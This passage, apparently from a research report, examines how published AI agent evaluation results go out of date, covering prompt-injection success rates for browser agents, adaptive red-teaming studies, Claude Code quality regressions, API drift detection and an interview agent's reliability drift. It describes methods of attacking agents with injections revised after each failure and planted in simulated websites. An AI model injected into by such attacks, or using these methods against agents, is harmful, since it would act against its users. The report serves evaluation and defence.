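| August 2025 | Chrome extension, acting without approval | Not stated | Not stated | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Chrome extension with Opus 4.5 | 100 per environment | Yes | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| July 2026 | Cowork with Opus 4.8 | 10 per scenario | Yes, but unclear to what | 31.5% | 0.08% |
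| July 2026 | Cowork with Mythos 5 | 10 per scenario | Yes, but unclear to what | 29.7% | 0% |
| July 2026 | Cowork with Opus 5 | 10 per scenario | Yes, but unclear to what | 3.70% | 0% |
| July 2026 | Cowork with Sonnet 5 | 10 per scenario | Yes, but unclear to what | 0.93% | 0% |

The results from the three dates don't form a trend, because Anthropic used a different test each time. In the July test, it chose environments in which the agent always sees the attack. Comparisons within that test are sounder, and they show large differences between models in the same product. Without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded about 30 times as often as attacks on Sonnet 5.

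The safeguards also changed. In August 2025 they included instructions to the model and blocks on some kinds of website. By July 2026 the strongest set was auto mode, which combined probes that screen incoming content with an action classifier like Claude Code's. A Cowork customer who turns auto mode off still has the probes, so neither July column describes that setup, and the browser results include no rate for it.

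Anthropic calls the July browser test adaptive, but it describes a curated set of attacks by professional red-teamers and doesn't say which model or safeguards they practised against. If they practised against an older model without auto mode, the 0% would show that auto mode stops those attacks, but it would be much weaker evidence about an attacker who has studied auto mode. Anthropic is clearer about its coding test, where the automated attacker practised on earlier models before Anthropic used it on the new ones.

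The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* shows how easily readers can overstate a result of zero successful attacks. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, that result would be compatible with a true success rate as high as about 2.3% at 95% confidence ($1 - 0.05^{1/129}$). The scenarios aren't a random sample, and attackers will look for cases the testers missed.

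### What OpenAI and Google have published

OpenAI's December 2025 post covers the agent in Atlas, its browser at the time. OpenAI had trained an automated attacker that revised its attacks after seeing how a simulated copy of the agent responded. The attacker found a new class of successful attacks, and OpenAI shipped a retrained model with stronger safeguards. The post does not report a success rate, with or without those safeguards, or the number of attempts per attack.

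OpenAI's system cards contain injection results, but they are hard to apply to a browser. The July 2025 scores for ChatGPT Agent leave out the product's safeguards. According to the technology site VentureBeat, OpenAI reported benchmark scores for GPT-5.2 without separating them by type of agent or number of attempts. A later VentureBeat comparison says the April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 gives a single injection score, for known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services.

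Google described Gemini 3 as its most secure model yet and reported improvements over earlier models, but VentureBeat found no absolute attack success rates by type of agent. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) cites Google's October 2026 safety report for attack success rates below 1% on newer Gemini models. The attacks came from a public competition and weren't adapted to those models.

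That figure is for the Gemini model, but Chrome users use an agent called auto browse. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* explains how the company tests auto browse on thousands of simulated websites, where engineers can place an injection at any point in a task. Google serves these sites under real web addresses so that the agent is less likely to recognise a test. This seems like a good way to measure a prompt-injection rate for auto browse, which would be more useful to Chrome users than the rate for Gemini.

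A benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with several developers and the UK and US government institutes comes closest to a comparison between companies. Anthropic tested models on 1,130 fixed attacks from it, across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

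None of these figures is a rate for a browser product, and comparisons between the models need some care. Anthropic ran the Claude models without extra safeguards but reached its competitors' models through public services that may have had some. Any such safeguards would favour the competitors, so they can't explain Claude's lead. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the models that people attacked in the original competition, so the attacks may work unusually well against it, and Anthropic warns against comparing Gemini's result directly.

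### Success over repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent. The chance that all $k$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each injection attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$. An attacker who can send 100 emails to the same inbox would therefore probably succeed, even though "99% of attacks blocked" sounds safe.

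Real attempts aren't independent, partly because many resemble one another. At a 3.70% success rate per attempt, the formula predicts that attackers would succeed within ten attempts in about 41 of the 129 scenarios in Anthropic's July test. They actually succeeded against Opus 5 in only 11. About 48 attempts succeeded in total, all in those 11 scenarios, where attacks worked more than four times in ten.

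Many successful attacks can come from a few methods. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which one automated tool found 7,132 working attacks and another found 4,282. Researchers retrained a small model on each collection and then attacked it with methods it hadn't seen. At worst, the model trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other. The researchers attribute this partly to rewordings of the same attacks in the larger collection. A vendor's claim to have tested "thousands of attacks" means little without a count of distinct methods.

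Attackers also learn from failure, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed than the first. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, started with injections that they had mostly found on live websites and revised each one after every failed attempt. They tested seven models on 1,024 tasks, with up to 64 attempts per task. The table compares the formula's predictions with measured results from several tests:

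| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 5, Anthropic's browser test | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan test | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Sonnet 5, BrowseSafe++ | 2.05% | 64 | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5, BrowseSafe++ | 0.49% | 64 | 27% | 65.23% |
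| Kimi K2, BrowseSafe++ | 0.59% | 64 | 32% | 95.41% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. For BrowseSafe++, the rate per attempt is the success rate of the original injection.

The formula's estimates are too high in the first five rows and far too low in the last two, so a reader can't use it to convert one published rate into another. Developers have to measure success over repeated attempts directly. Anthropic did this in July 2026 by reporting both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. Its November 2025 figure of 1.4% is only the share of attempts that succeeded, but a reader could easily mistake it for the chance that an attacker with 100 attempts eventually gets through.

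Outside the laboratory, repeated attempts may expose an attacker, and the developer may fix the weakness before the hundredth attempt. But an attacker doesn't need to target one person repeatedly, because one malicious public page can reach every agent that visits it. An attack that works on one agent will probably work on others with the same configuration.

### Independent tests with adaptive attackers

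*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) separates fixed attacks, which testers write without seeing the deployed defence, from adaptive ones, which they revise after seeing how that defence responds. Fixed attacks are easy to rerun after an update, but their results can badly mislead someone choosing between products.

In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model, and the adapted injections succeeded on 30.66% to 95.41%. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 both looked safer than Sonnet 5 against the original injections, but Sonnet 5 resisted the adapted ones best by a wide margin.

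These rates include attacks that only change the agent's answer. When the attacker's goal was to change something in an application, adapted attacks succeeded on 7.90% of tasks for Sonnet 5 and 28.52% for GPT-5.5. Chen and colleagues ran the models in their own sandbox, so the results don't describe Claude in Chrome or ChatGPT with their product safeguards. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, which sells a rival browser agent, and this is another reason for outside replication.

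The ranking of defences can also reverse. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that fixed attacks on one type of web agent succeeded 15.9% of the time against the SnapGuard defence and 70.4% against the DeAction defence. Adaptive attacks succeeded 80.6% and 74.1% of the time, respectively. A buyer who relied on the fixed test would have picked SnapGuard, which did worse against adaptive attacks.

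Adaptive attacks don't always succeed more often than standard ones. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time against Progent, a defence that works outside the model, while adaptive attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time. The researchers wrote one adaptive attack by hand, so a more persistent attacker might do better. Still, more persuasive wording may help an attacker less when the defence is outside the model.

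### Why a rate goes stale when the agent stays the same

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind kept the same defending models and changed only the model that ran the attacks, which separates the attacker's effect from the agent's. They used 100 artificial tool-use tasks, none of them in a browser, and turned off Google's defences outside the model.

None of three weaker Gemini models succeeded in attacking Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked a copy of itself, it succeeded on 13% of tasks within 150 attempts and on 34% within the full budget of 320. Against the older Gemini 3.8 Flash, a copy of the same model succeeded on 27% of tasks within 150 attempts, while Gemini 4 Argon succeeded on 66%. Google documented the two models about a month apart, in September and October 2026. A rate measured with the best attacker available in September could therefore have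 been far too low by October, even though the defending model had not changed.

The attacker's goals in this experiment were mostly harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure. A model might more often resist a request to steal data, so the rates may not apply well to real attacks. But the harmless goals don't explain why the rates rose with a stronger attacker.

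Anthropic's results for Opus 4.5 support the same conclusion, though less clearly. *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, online by late August 2026, reports that the company retired its original browser test because no attack in it succeeded against Anthropic's newest models, even without probes or classifiers. On a replacement test with stronger attacks, Opus 4.5 failed 17.6% of the time without safeguards and 16.7% with the strongest safeguards from November 2025. Anthropic had previously published a rate of 1.4% for that model with its improved safeguards.

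The two figures aren't directly comparable because, as Anthropic notes, it had turned extended thinking on and replaced the grader. The new grader produces fewer false positives, which would lower the rate. Thinking may have raised it, as it did for Opus 4.8 in the July test, from 17.8% to 31.5%. But that rate less than doubled, while Opus 4.5's rose about twelvefold, so the stronger attacks probably account for much of the rise.

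It is unclear whether attackers had improved since November or the first test had been too easy. Either way, a customer still relying on the 1.4% would have badly underestimated the risk. Anthropic revealed this by running an old model on the new test, and other developers could do the same whenever they replace a test. They should also publish the date of the attacks and some description of the attacker with each rate, because a much stronger attacker is a reason to update the rate even if the product hasn't changed.

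### Whether to publish the rates

The main argument for publishing injection rates is that users can act on them. OpenAI advises people to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, to give it narrow instructions and to check its requests for confirmation. In the pilot, Anthropic let users block individual sites and advised them to avoid financial, legal and medical ones. A published rate helps users decide how strictly to follow this advice. Willison (2025) considered 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining when releasing such an agent would be a good idea. A shop that uses an agent only to compare prices, without logging in anywhere, might reasonably accept the same rate.

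His criticism also shows why companies may be reluctant to publish. Anthropic opened itself to the criticism by publishing a number, and a company that publishes nothing gives critics less to work with. This commercial reason for silence gets weaker as more developers publish comparable rates.

The security argument for withholding results is that they help attackers. A breakdown by product and type of attack shows attackers where to concentrate, and they could copy the text of a successful attack into a web page. The argument is much weaker for an overall rate, because attackers can try a product themselves, while most customers have neither the skill nor the time to test it.

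Kurakin and colleagues note that most researchers don't share their adaptive attackers, for legitimate fear of misuse, so outsiders can't rerun the same test on each new model. Chen and colleagues did make their injections available. They acknowledge the risk of misuse but value giving real examples to people building defences. Their decision is easier to defend because most of the injections were already on public websites.

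Supporters of publication would release the prompt-injection rate with safeguards on and off for each model and type of agent, along with the number of attempts, the date, the harm successful attacks caused, and whether the attackers had adapted to the final defence. Those who favour withholding details would release a general finding and advice for users, and would share the attacks, the most effective methods and any unfixed weaknesses only with trusted testers.

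These two lists conflict less than they seem to, since customers don't need the attack texts and attackers learn little from the number of attempts. The conflict is hard to resolve when one type of attack has a high success rate and the developer hasn't fixed it yet. The developer could then publish the overall rate immediately and the breakdown by attack type after the fix. In its December post, OpenAI did almost the reverse. It demonstrated an attack that it had already used to strengthen Atlas but gave users no indication of how often attacks succeeded.

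## Claude Code: an agent that changed without a new model

An agent can get worse without an attacker, while its customers still see the same model name. This happened to Claude Code in August and September 2025 and again in March and April 2026. Anthropic explained what failed and why each time, in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026).

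| Dates | What changed | Who noticed the effects |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August to 4 September 2025 | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Misconfigured servers produced stray characters and syntax errors | Some users of Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| 25 or 26 August to 12 September 2025 | A compiler fault sometimes dropped the likeliest next token | Users of Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |
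| 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Default reasoning effort went from high to medium | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| 26 March to 10 April 2026 | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who returned to a session after an hour |
| 16 to 20 April 2026 | A new line in the system prompt limited the length of answers | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

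### The server faults of 2025

The 2025 faults were in the servers that run Claude models, so they also affected people who didn't use Claude Code. Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late that month. On 29 August, a routine change in how it spread requests across servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the jump to the change. It began deploying a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the routing error first appeared, and finished on the last cloud platform two weeks later.

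About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. As with repeated injection attempts, the chance of hitting the fault at least once grows with the number of messages. Even at 0.8% per message, someone sending 45 independent messages would have about a 30% chance of hitting it. But a user who reached a wrong server tended to stay on it, so some people had a much larger share of their messages misrouted than the average over all requests.

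Anthropic's benchmarks, safety tests and small trial releases didn't catch the problem. Anthropic explains that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its scores didn't reflect what users were seeing. The tests were also noisy, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The compiler fault was particularly hard to find. An earlier workaround had been hiding it, and after Anthropic removed the workaround, the fault came and went depending on factors like whether debugging tools were on.

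### The product changes of 2026

The 2026 changes were all in the harness or its settings, and people who called the models directly through Anthropic's API saw no difference. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" that the models had not caused. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), symptoms varied widely depending on when people used the product and which features they relied on, so a common cause was hard to see.

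Anthropic's tests had shown that lower reasoning effort led to slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, which Anthropic considered a good tradeoff. It announced the change inside the product and later made the setting easier to find. Most users stayed on medium effort, but Anthropic reversed the change after 34 days because of user complaints.

The deleted reasoning was a bug. When a session had been idle for over an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn, so the model continued without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw the agent forget things and repeat itself. The faulty code had passed human and automated review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and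 engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

The new line in the system prompt told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 words. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. After the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

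A drop of that size is easy to miss. Anthropic doesn't name the test or say whether the drop was 3 percentage points. If it was, and the agent passed 70% of 500 tasks before the change, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 points, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between its task results before and after. The drop would then be only about 1.5 standard errors, and the test would need roughly 930 tasks for it to reach two.

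After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. That is a sensible way to catch misrouted requests, but tests that call the models directly could not have found any of the 2026 problems. In April 2026 it promised that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code and that it would run a broad set of tests for every change to the system prompt, but it did not promise to publish the results.

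### What a model name keeps fixed

Some model names, such as OpenAI's "gpt-5-chat-latest", are aliases that the provider can point at a newer version without telling anyone. A dated name, like "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", signals that the provider will keep serving the same version.

A snapshot protects a developer from a planned change of model, but the harness can still change, and so can the hardware and software that run the model, which is where the 2025 faults were. Developers who build on an API can set the reasoning effort, system prompt and tools themselves, but Claude Code's customers start with Anthropic's choices. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that most command-line coding agents also update themselves or press their users to update.

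One study measured how much harness updates matter by running the same open-weight model in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding agent. Each release attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice. The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend. Average token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest, so customers who pay by the token were paying more for an agent that was no better at fixing bugs.

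The updates probably explain only part of the 16-point range in the solve rate. The two runs of each release gave different results on 12.3% of tasks, and at that rate chance alone would spread the solve rates of 35 identical releases over roughly 10 points. Ben Sghaier and colleagues treat the changes in solve rate as real effects of the updates because the two runs gave similar results overall, but that seems too strong.

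### Testing the same name again

The best-known study of this kind dates from 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found large differences between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that these were openly different versions, so the study isn't evidence of hidden change. As a baseline, the researchers also put the same questions to the same version again, and 2.8% and 7.0% of its answers differed, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

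*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested the alias gpt-5-chat-latest with 14 opening prompts about conspiracies, mania and pseudoscience. The study had another model play the user for 20 turns and compared the results with those of an earlier benchmark that used the same prompts. In August 2025, the alias showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. In October, helpful behaviour exceeded harmful behaviour by a similar factor.

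The comparison used only fourteen prompts, a model did the grading, and different people ran the two tests. But OpenAI's other alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, scored about the same both times, so a difference in method is less likely to have caused the reversal. An August safety result for the alias that reversed would have been badly wrong by October. Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT product, so even a recent API result may not describe the product people use.

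Chauvin and colleagues looked for changes on a much larger scale. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 model endpoints (the addresses at which a provider serves a model) and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. They flagged an endpoint when these probabilities shifted far more than usual. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Thirty-four of the 37 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable. Two providers declined to give details, though one of them said it makes changes regularly.

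The method detects changes but doesn't show whether the model got better or worse, and at least one of the 37 changes was probably superficial. It also needs providers to reveal token probabilities, which many don't. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for these probabilities by searching for prompts on which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first. A tiny change in the model can then alter which token is more likely, so the change can be detected from the replies alone.

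This kind of monitoring would not have helped much with Claude Code. When the routing error affected 0.8% of requests, a monitor that sent one request an hour would have reached a wrong server about once every five days. In 2026 the monitor would have detected nothing, because the API had not changed.

A difference between two days may also be chance. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that database code Sonnet 4 wrote one day passed every test, but its code for the same job the next day failed one test. The researchers suspect an unannounced change to the infrastructure. One failure is very weak evidence for that, since a model can write different code each time.

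### What regression tests catch

A regression test compares a new version of an agent with the old one before release. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers and found that most evidence about these tests comes from controlled experiments and much less from real engineering work. The four-month pilot in *AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) is therefore useful despite its small size.

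AgentEval divides an agent's run into steps, such as choosing a tool and filling in its parameters. A judge model scores each step, and the software traces a failure to the step that caused it. From September 2025 to January 2026, 18 engineers in three teams used AgentEval. They classified 8 of its 23 alerts as genuine regressions, 12 as borderline cases and 3 as false alarms. In one case, a team had replaced a structured instruction with free-form text. AgentEval flagged worse parameters in the step that looks up a customer's account, and the team reversed the change within hours.

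In the pilot, 35% of the alerts were clearly genuine, or 87% if every borderline case is counted as genuine. Guo and colleagues report that 88% of alerts were right in simulated updates, so the pilot matches the simulation only if the borderline cases are counted. The pilot also can't measure how many regressions AgentEval missed, because nobody had a complete list of them.

Scoring each step seems to help with the problem Anthropic had in 2025, when some of Claude's mistakes didn't show in the final result because it had already recovered from them. AgentEval, which scores each step, found 89% of the failing steps that experts had marked in 150 test cases, while a judge given only the final output found 41%.

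More sensitive tests can produce too many false alarms. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a release check that its developers tried on two halves of the same usage data, with no change between them. A simple version raised at least one false alarm in 98% of trials because it treated every turn as independent, even though a few heavy users could shift the results. A corrected version did so in 4.5% of trials, but with the product's current traffic it could detect only large regressions and would probably have missed a 3% drop.

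Developers can't easily save money by running only the tests that a change might affect. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) notes that developers can't tell directly from a change to an agent which test questions it will affect. For example, few people would have expected Anthropic's limit on answer length to make the agent worse at coding.

### New results or a line in a change log

A published score describes the configuration the developer meant to sell. A bug makes the product depart from that configuration until the developer fixes it, and then the score applies again. A public log entry was therefore enough for the server faults and the deleted reasoning, as long as it gave the dates and the models affected so that customers could recheck work from those days. If a fault was active during the test, the developer should rerun the test. A quick rerun after a repair is also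 sensible, because the repair may not restore exactly the old behaviour. Anthropic warned, for example, that its fix for the compiler fault could slightly change which tokens the model considers.

Anthropic should have published new results when it changed the default reasoning effort. The change was deliberate and applied to everyone who hadn't picked a setting, so for 34 days a score measured at high effort did not describe what most customers were using. Anthropic had already compared the two settings, so publishing the comparison would have taken little work. A developer that publishes results for every effort level at launch could handle a change like this with one line in the log, noting that the default is now medium and pointing to the medium results.

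Changes to prompts and other harness code are harder to sort because their effects are hard to predict and there are many of them. Codex, for example, had 518 releases in 293 days. Developers could test all such changes privately and publish new results when a score changes by more than it varies between identical runs. Ben Sghaier and colleagues report that the Qwen Code releases that did worse had most often changed how the harness manages context or communicates with the model, and that changes to security components rarely did harm. This is a correlation in one product, but Anthropic's reasoning bug is consistent with it.

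The Qwen Code study measured only bug fixing and cost, so it does not show that security changes need no new results. Claude Code's switch to auto mode, for example, may not have changed its coding scores, but it made obsolete any earlier result about how often the agent asks before acting. A developer that changes permissions, tools or safeguards should therefore have to repeat the safety tests that depend on them. Anthropic did not report in either of its post-mortems whether the faults affected safety.

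A log also has to show corrections to earlier entries. On 9 September 2025, Willison (2025) quoted an Anthropic notice that listed one bug as resolved and said it affected only Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Three days later, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, added Opus 3 to the affected models. A customer who had read only the first notice would have had no reason to recheck work done with Opus 3. A log can also list only the changes a developer knows about. Anthropic's routing error ran for weeks before anyone there identified it, so developers also need to repeat some tests on a schedule, even when they have logged no changes.

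## A job-interview agent rated for five months: how long a result stays informative

When a developer has logged no changes to an agent, how often it should repeat a test depends on how fast the agent's behaviour drifts. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) estimated this for an agent that interviews job applicants. Their central estimate was that about five weeks after a test, the company could no longer tell whether the agent's behaviour had changed as much as it did around its biggest update.

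### The agent and its reviewers

The agent, Zara, conducts live video interviews for micro1, a firm that recruits people for AI training and other remote work. Zara ran roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week during the study, and a fault in any of them could harm the candidate's application.

From late March to August 2026, micro1 had trainers watch recordings of finished interviews and fill in a checklist. Its items fall into nine families: conversation structure, interruption handling, latency (how long Zara takes to reply), speech pacing, coherence, synchronisation of sound and picture, freezes, audio quality and interview outcome. An interview's score for a family is the share of that family's items it passed. Zhang and Esposito average the nine scores into an index, expressed in standard deviations. The trainers also gave each interview an overall mark out of 10 and flagged critical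 failures, such as a dropped session.

The data cover 2,611 interviews in 14 batches, roughly two weeks apart. Reviewer A scored part of every batch and worked alone until 21 May, when Reviewer B joined and scored about half of each batch. Reviewer C scored only 47 recordings. The change log lists three updates that affected the live agent's behaviour, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. Daily counts of support tickets, available from May, provide a check that doesn't depend on the reviewers.

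The working paper lists no author affiliations and has no statement of interests, so a reader can't tell whether either author has a tie to micro1. The paper uses micro1's code history, payroll figures and ticket counts, which suggests that the firm at least cooperated. A tie would matter most for the finding that Zara improved, which is more flattering to the firm than the finding that test results go out of date quickly.

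### How a stricter reviewer hid the improvement

On the same batches, B scored interviews 0.79 standard deviations lower than A. The average score of a batch therefore depended on who had scored it. Leaving out Reviewer C, the average is

$$\bar{y} = \theta + s_B\,\gamma_B + \text{noise}$$

Here $\theta$ is Zara's reliability on A's scale, $s_B$ is the share of recordings that B scored, and $\gamma_B$ is B's severity, $-0.79$. In the batch of 10 August, B scored 112 of 260 recordings, or 43%, which lowered the average by about 0.34 ($0.43 \times 0.79$). Between 9 May and that batch, Zara's adjusted score rose by 0.48, but the raw average rose by only 0.13.

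The raw trend was flat over the whole period, at 0.002 standard deviations a month. Once Zhang and Esposito adjusted for the reviewers and smoothed out noise between batches, the index showed a rise of 0.53 from 29 March to 10 August. Managers who looked only at the raw averages would have concluded that five months of engineering had not improved the agent.

The adjustment is possible only because A and B scored the same batches. If A had left the day B arrived, nobody could have told whether lower scores came from a stricter reviewer or a worse agent. A's own scores, which need no adjustment, rose slightly faster than the adjusted index, which makes the improvement more credible. The gap between the two reviewers varied from 0.53 to 0.90 across batches, so the method is better suited to measuring a trend over months than the level of any one batch.

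A single correction for strictness would not have worked either, because B was 1.40 standard deviations harsher than A on latency but only 0.13 harsher on conversation structure. The two largely agreed on items that recorded an event, such as a frozen picture, and disagreed more on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. B also flagged fewer critical failures than A.

Developers who use a language model to score their agents have the same problem whenever they switch to a new version of it. The new judge may be stricter on some criteria and more lenient on others, so scores can change even if the agent hasn't. Anthropic, for example, replaced the grader in its browser tests between its two injection rates for Opus 4.5. The problem is easier to fix with software than with people. Before the old version is retired, a developer can have both versions score the same saved runs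 and publish the difference for each criterion.

Around the April update, the index rose by 0.20, but the share of interviews with a critical failure also rose, by 4.7 percentage points. That share peaked at 6.3% in early May and fell to 2.5% by August. Some of these may have been recording errors rather than interview failures, because a candidate who reconnected could trigger a second recording that overwrote the first. Either way, a company that published only the index would have reported an improvement in April and left out the rise in critical failures.

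Even the nine separate checklist scores may not reflect every fault. On a pre-release version of Zara, the average overall mark fell from 8.5 to 3.9 while those scores barely moved, evidently because the reviewer had seen a fault that the checklist didn't cover.

Support tickets also suggest that Zara improved. The number of tickets about interviews did not fall, but their ratio to tickets about technical issues in general fell by about 10% a month, and the number per interview fell by about 7% a month. Only some people complain after a bad interview, and the mix of applicants changed over the summer, so the tickets are better evidence that Zara improved than of how much it improved.

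### The useful life of a result

Suppose a company tests its agent, then stops testing and makes no updates of its own. Straight after the test, its estimate of the agent's reliability has an error with variance $P$. Each week the agent then moves by an unpredictable amount with variance $q$. If the weekly movements are independent, their variances add, so after $s$ weeks the variance of the company's error is

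$$P + qs$$

The standard deviation of the error is the square root of this. Once it equals $D$, the smallest change the company cares about, the old result is not much use for ruling out such a change. Setting $P + qs = D^2$ gives the useful life:

$$s = \frac{D^2 - P}{q}$$

Zhang and Esposito estimate that the movement the change log can't account for has a standard deviation of 0.086 a week, so $q = 0.086^2 \approx 0.0074$. For $D$ they use 0.20, the change in the index around the April update. Their forecasts imply that $P$ is about 0.003. The useful life is therefore

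$$s = \frac{0.04 - 0.003}{0.0074} \approx 5 \text{ weeks}$$

Even a test large enough to measure perfectly ($P = 0$) would extend this period by only about three days, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from what happens after the test. The choice of $D$ matters much more, since the formula squares it. A customer who only minds changes of 0.40 or more could rely on the same result for nearly five months.

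Five weeks is also a fairly generous limit. If the errors are normally distributed, there is about a 32% chance that by then the agent differs from its last estimate by more than 0.20. A company that would accept only a 5% chance has to retest once the standard deviation reaches about 0.10 ($0.20/1.96$), after roughly one week. So "good for five weeks" means little unless the publisher also states the size of change and the risk it is allowing for.

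The critical-failure rate goes out of date quickly too. Four weeks after a test, the standard deviation of the forecast is 1.9 percentage points, and after twelve weeks it is 2.9. The rate's highest and lowest values were only about four points apart, so a company that went a quarter without testing would not know whether its rate was near the best or the worst it had seen.

### How often to test

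The useful life of a result doesn't settle how often to test, because tests cost money and some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose each test costs $c$ and the company tests every $h$ weeks, so that testing costs $c/h$ a week. Between tests, the variance from drift grows from zero to $qh$, which averages $qh/2$. If each unit of variance costs the company $k$ a week through worse decisions, the total weekly cost is

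$$\frac{c}{h} + k\left(P + \frac{qh}{2}\right)$$

Testing more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest when $c/h^2 = kq/2$, which gives the best interval:

$$h^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{kq}}$$

This treats $P$ as fixed, which is reasonable if the sampling error in each test is small compared with the drift between tests.

A company should test more often if its agent drifts faster or its mistakes cost more, and less often if each test is expensive. Because of the square root, cutting the cost of a test to a quarter only halves the best interval. $k$ grows with the number of people who use the agent. The number of Zara's interviews roughly doubled during 2026, which would shorten the best interval by about 29% if nothing else changed.

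Zhang and Esposito don't calculate $h^*$ for micro1 because they don't know $k$, but a reader can work backwards from the schedule the firm chose. micro1 paid its reviewers \$7,806 a month, or about \$3,600 every two weeks. At that price and with $q = 0.0074$, testing every two weeks is best if acting on an estimate that is wrong by 0.20 costs around \$10,000 a week. If the same mistake cost \$1,500 a week, testing every five weeks would be enough. These figures are rough because they leave out the engineers' time, but a manager can probably judge the cost of a mistake more easily than $k$.

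This formula counts only the company's own costs. If an interview freezes and the candidate loses a job, most of the loss falls on the candidate, and micro1 may never hear about it. A company that sets the interval by its own costs will tend to test less often than the people affected would want. That is an argument for outside rules, although a single interval for every agent would ignore large differences in drift and harm.

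A test also doesn't help the company if the company can't act on the results. micro1's reviewers delivered findings every two weeks, but the company updated the live agent only three times in five months. For most of that time, faster fixes would probably have helped more than extra tests. But a customer who reads a published result can respond straight away by using the agent less or choosing another one.

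### How far to trust the five weeks

The estimate is based on fourteen batches from one agent, and the last batch was incomplete. The 95% interval for the weekly drift runs from 0.041 to 0.180, which gives a result a useful life of between 1 and 21 weeks. A company could cite that range to defend testing as often as every week or as rarely as a little more than twice a year. Even so, the study suggests that a launch report would be a poor guide to Zara a year later.

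A more basic problem is that the index moved in a few steps, around the April update, in late May and around the July updates, rather than drifting steadily. When Zhang and Esposito allowed the index in their model to jump by any amount at the updates and in late May, the estimated drift fell to zero, though with so few batches the true drift could still be substantial. Nearly all the evidence for unexplained drift therefore comes from one jump of 0.34 between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, when the change log shows no update to the live agent.

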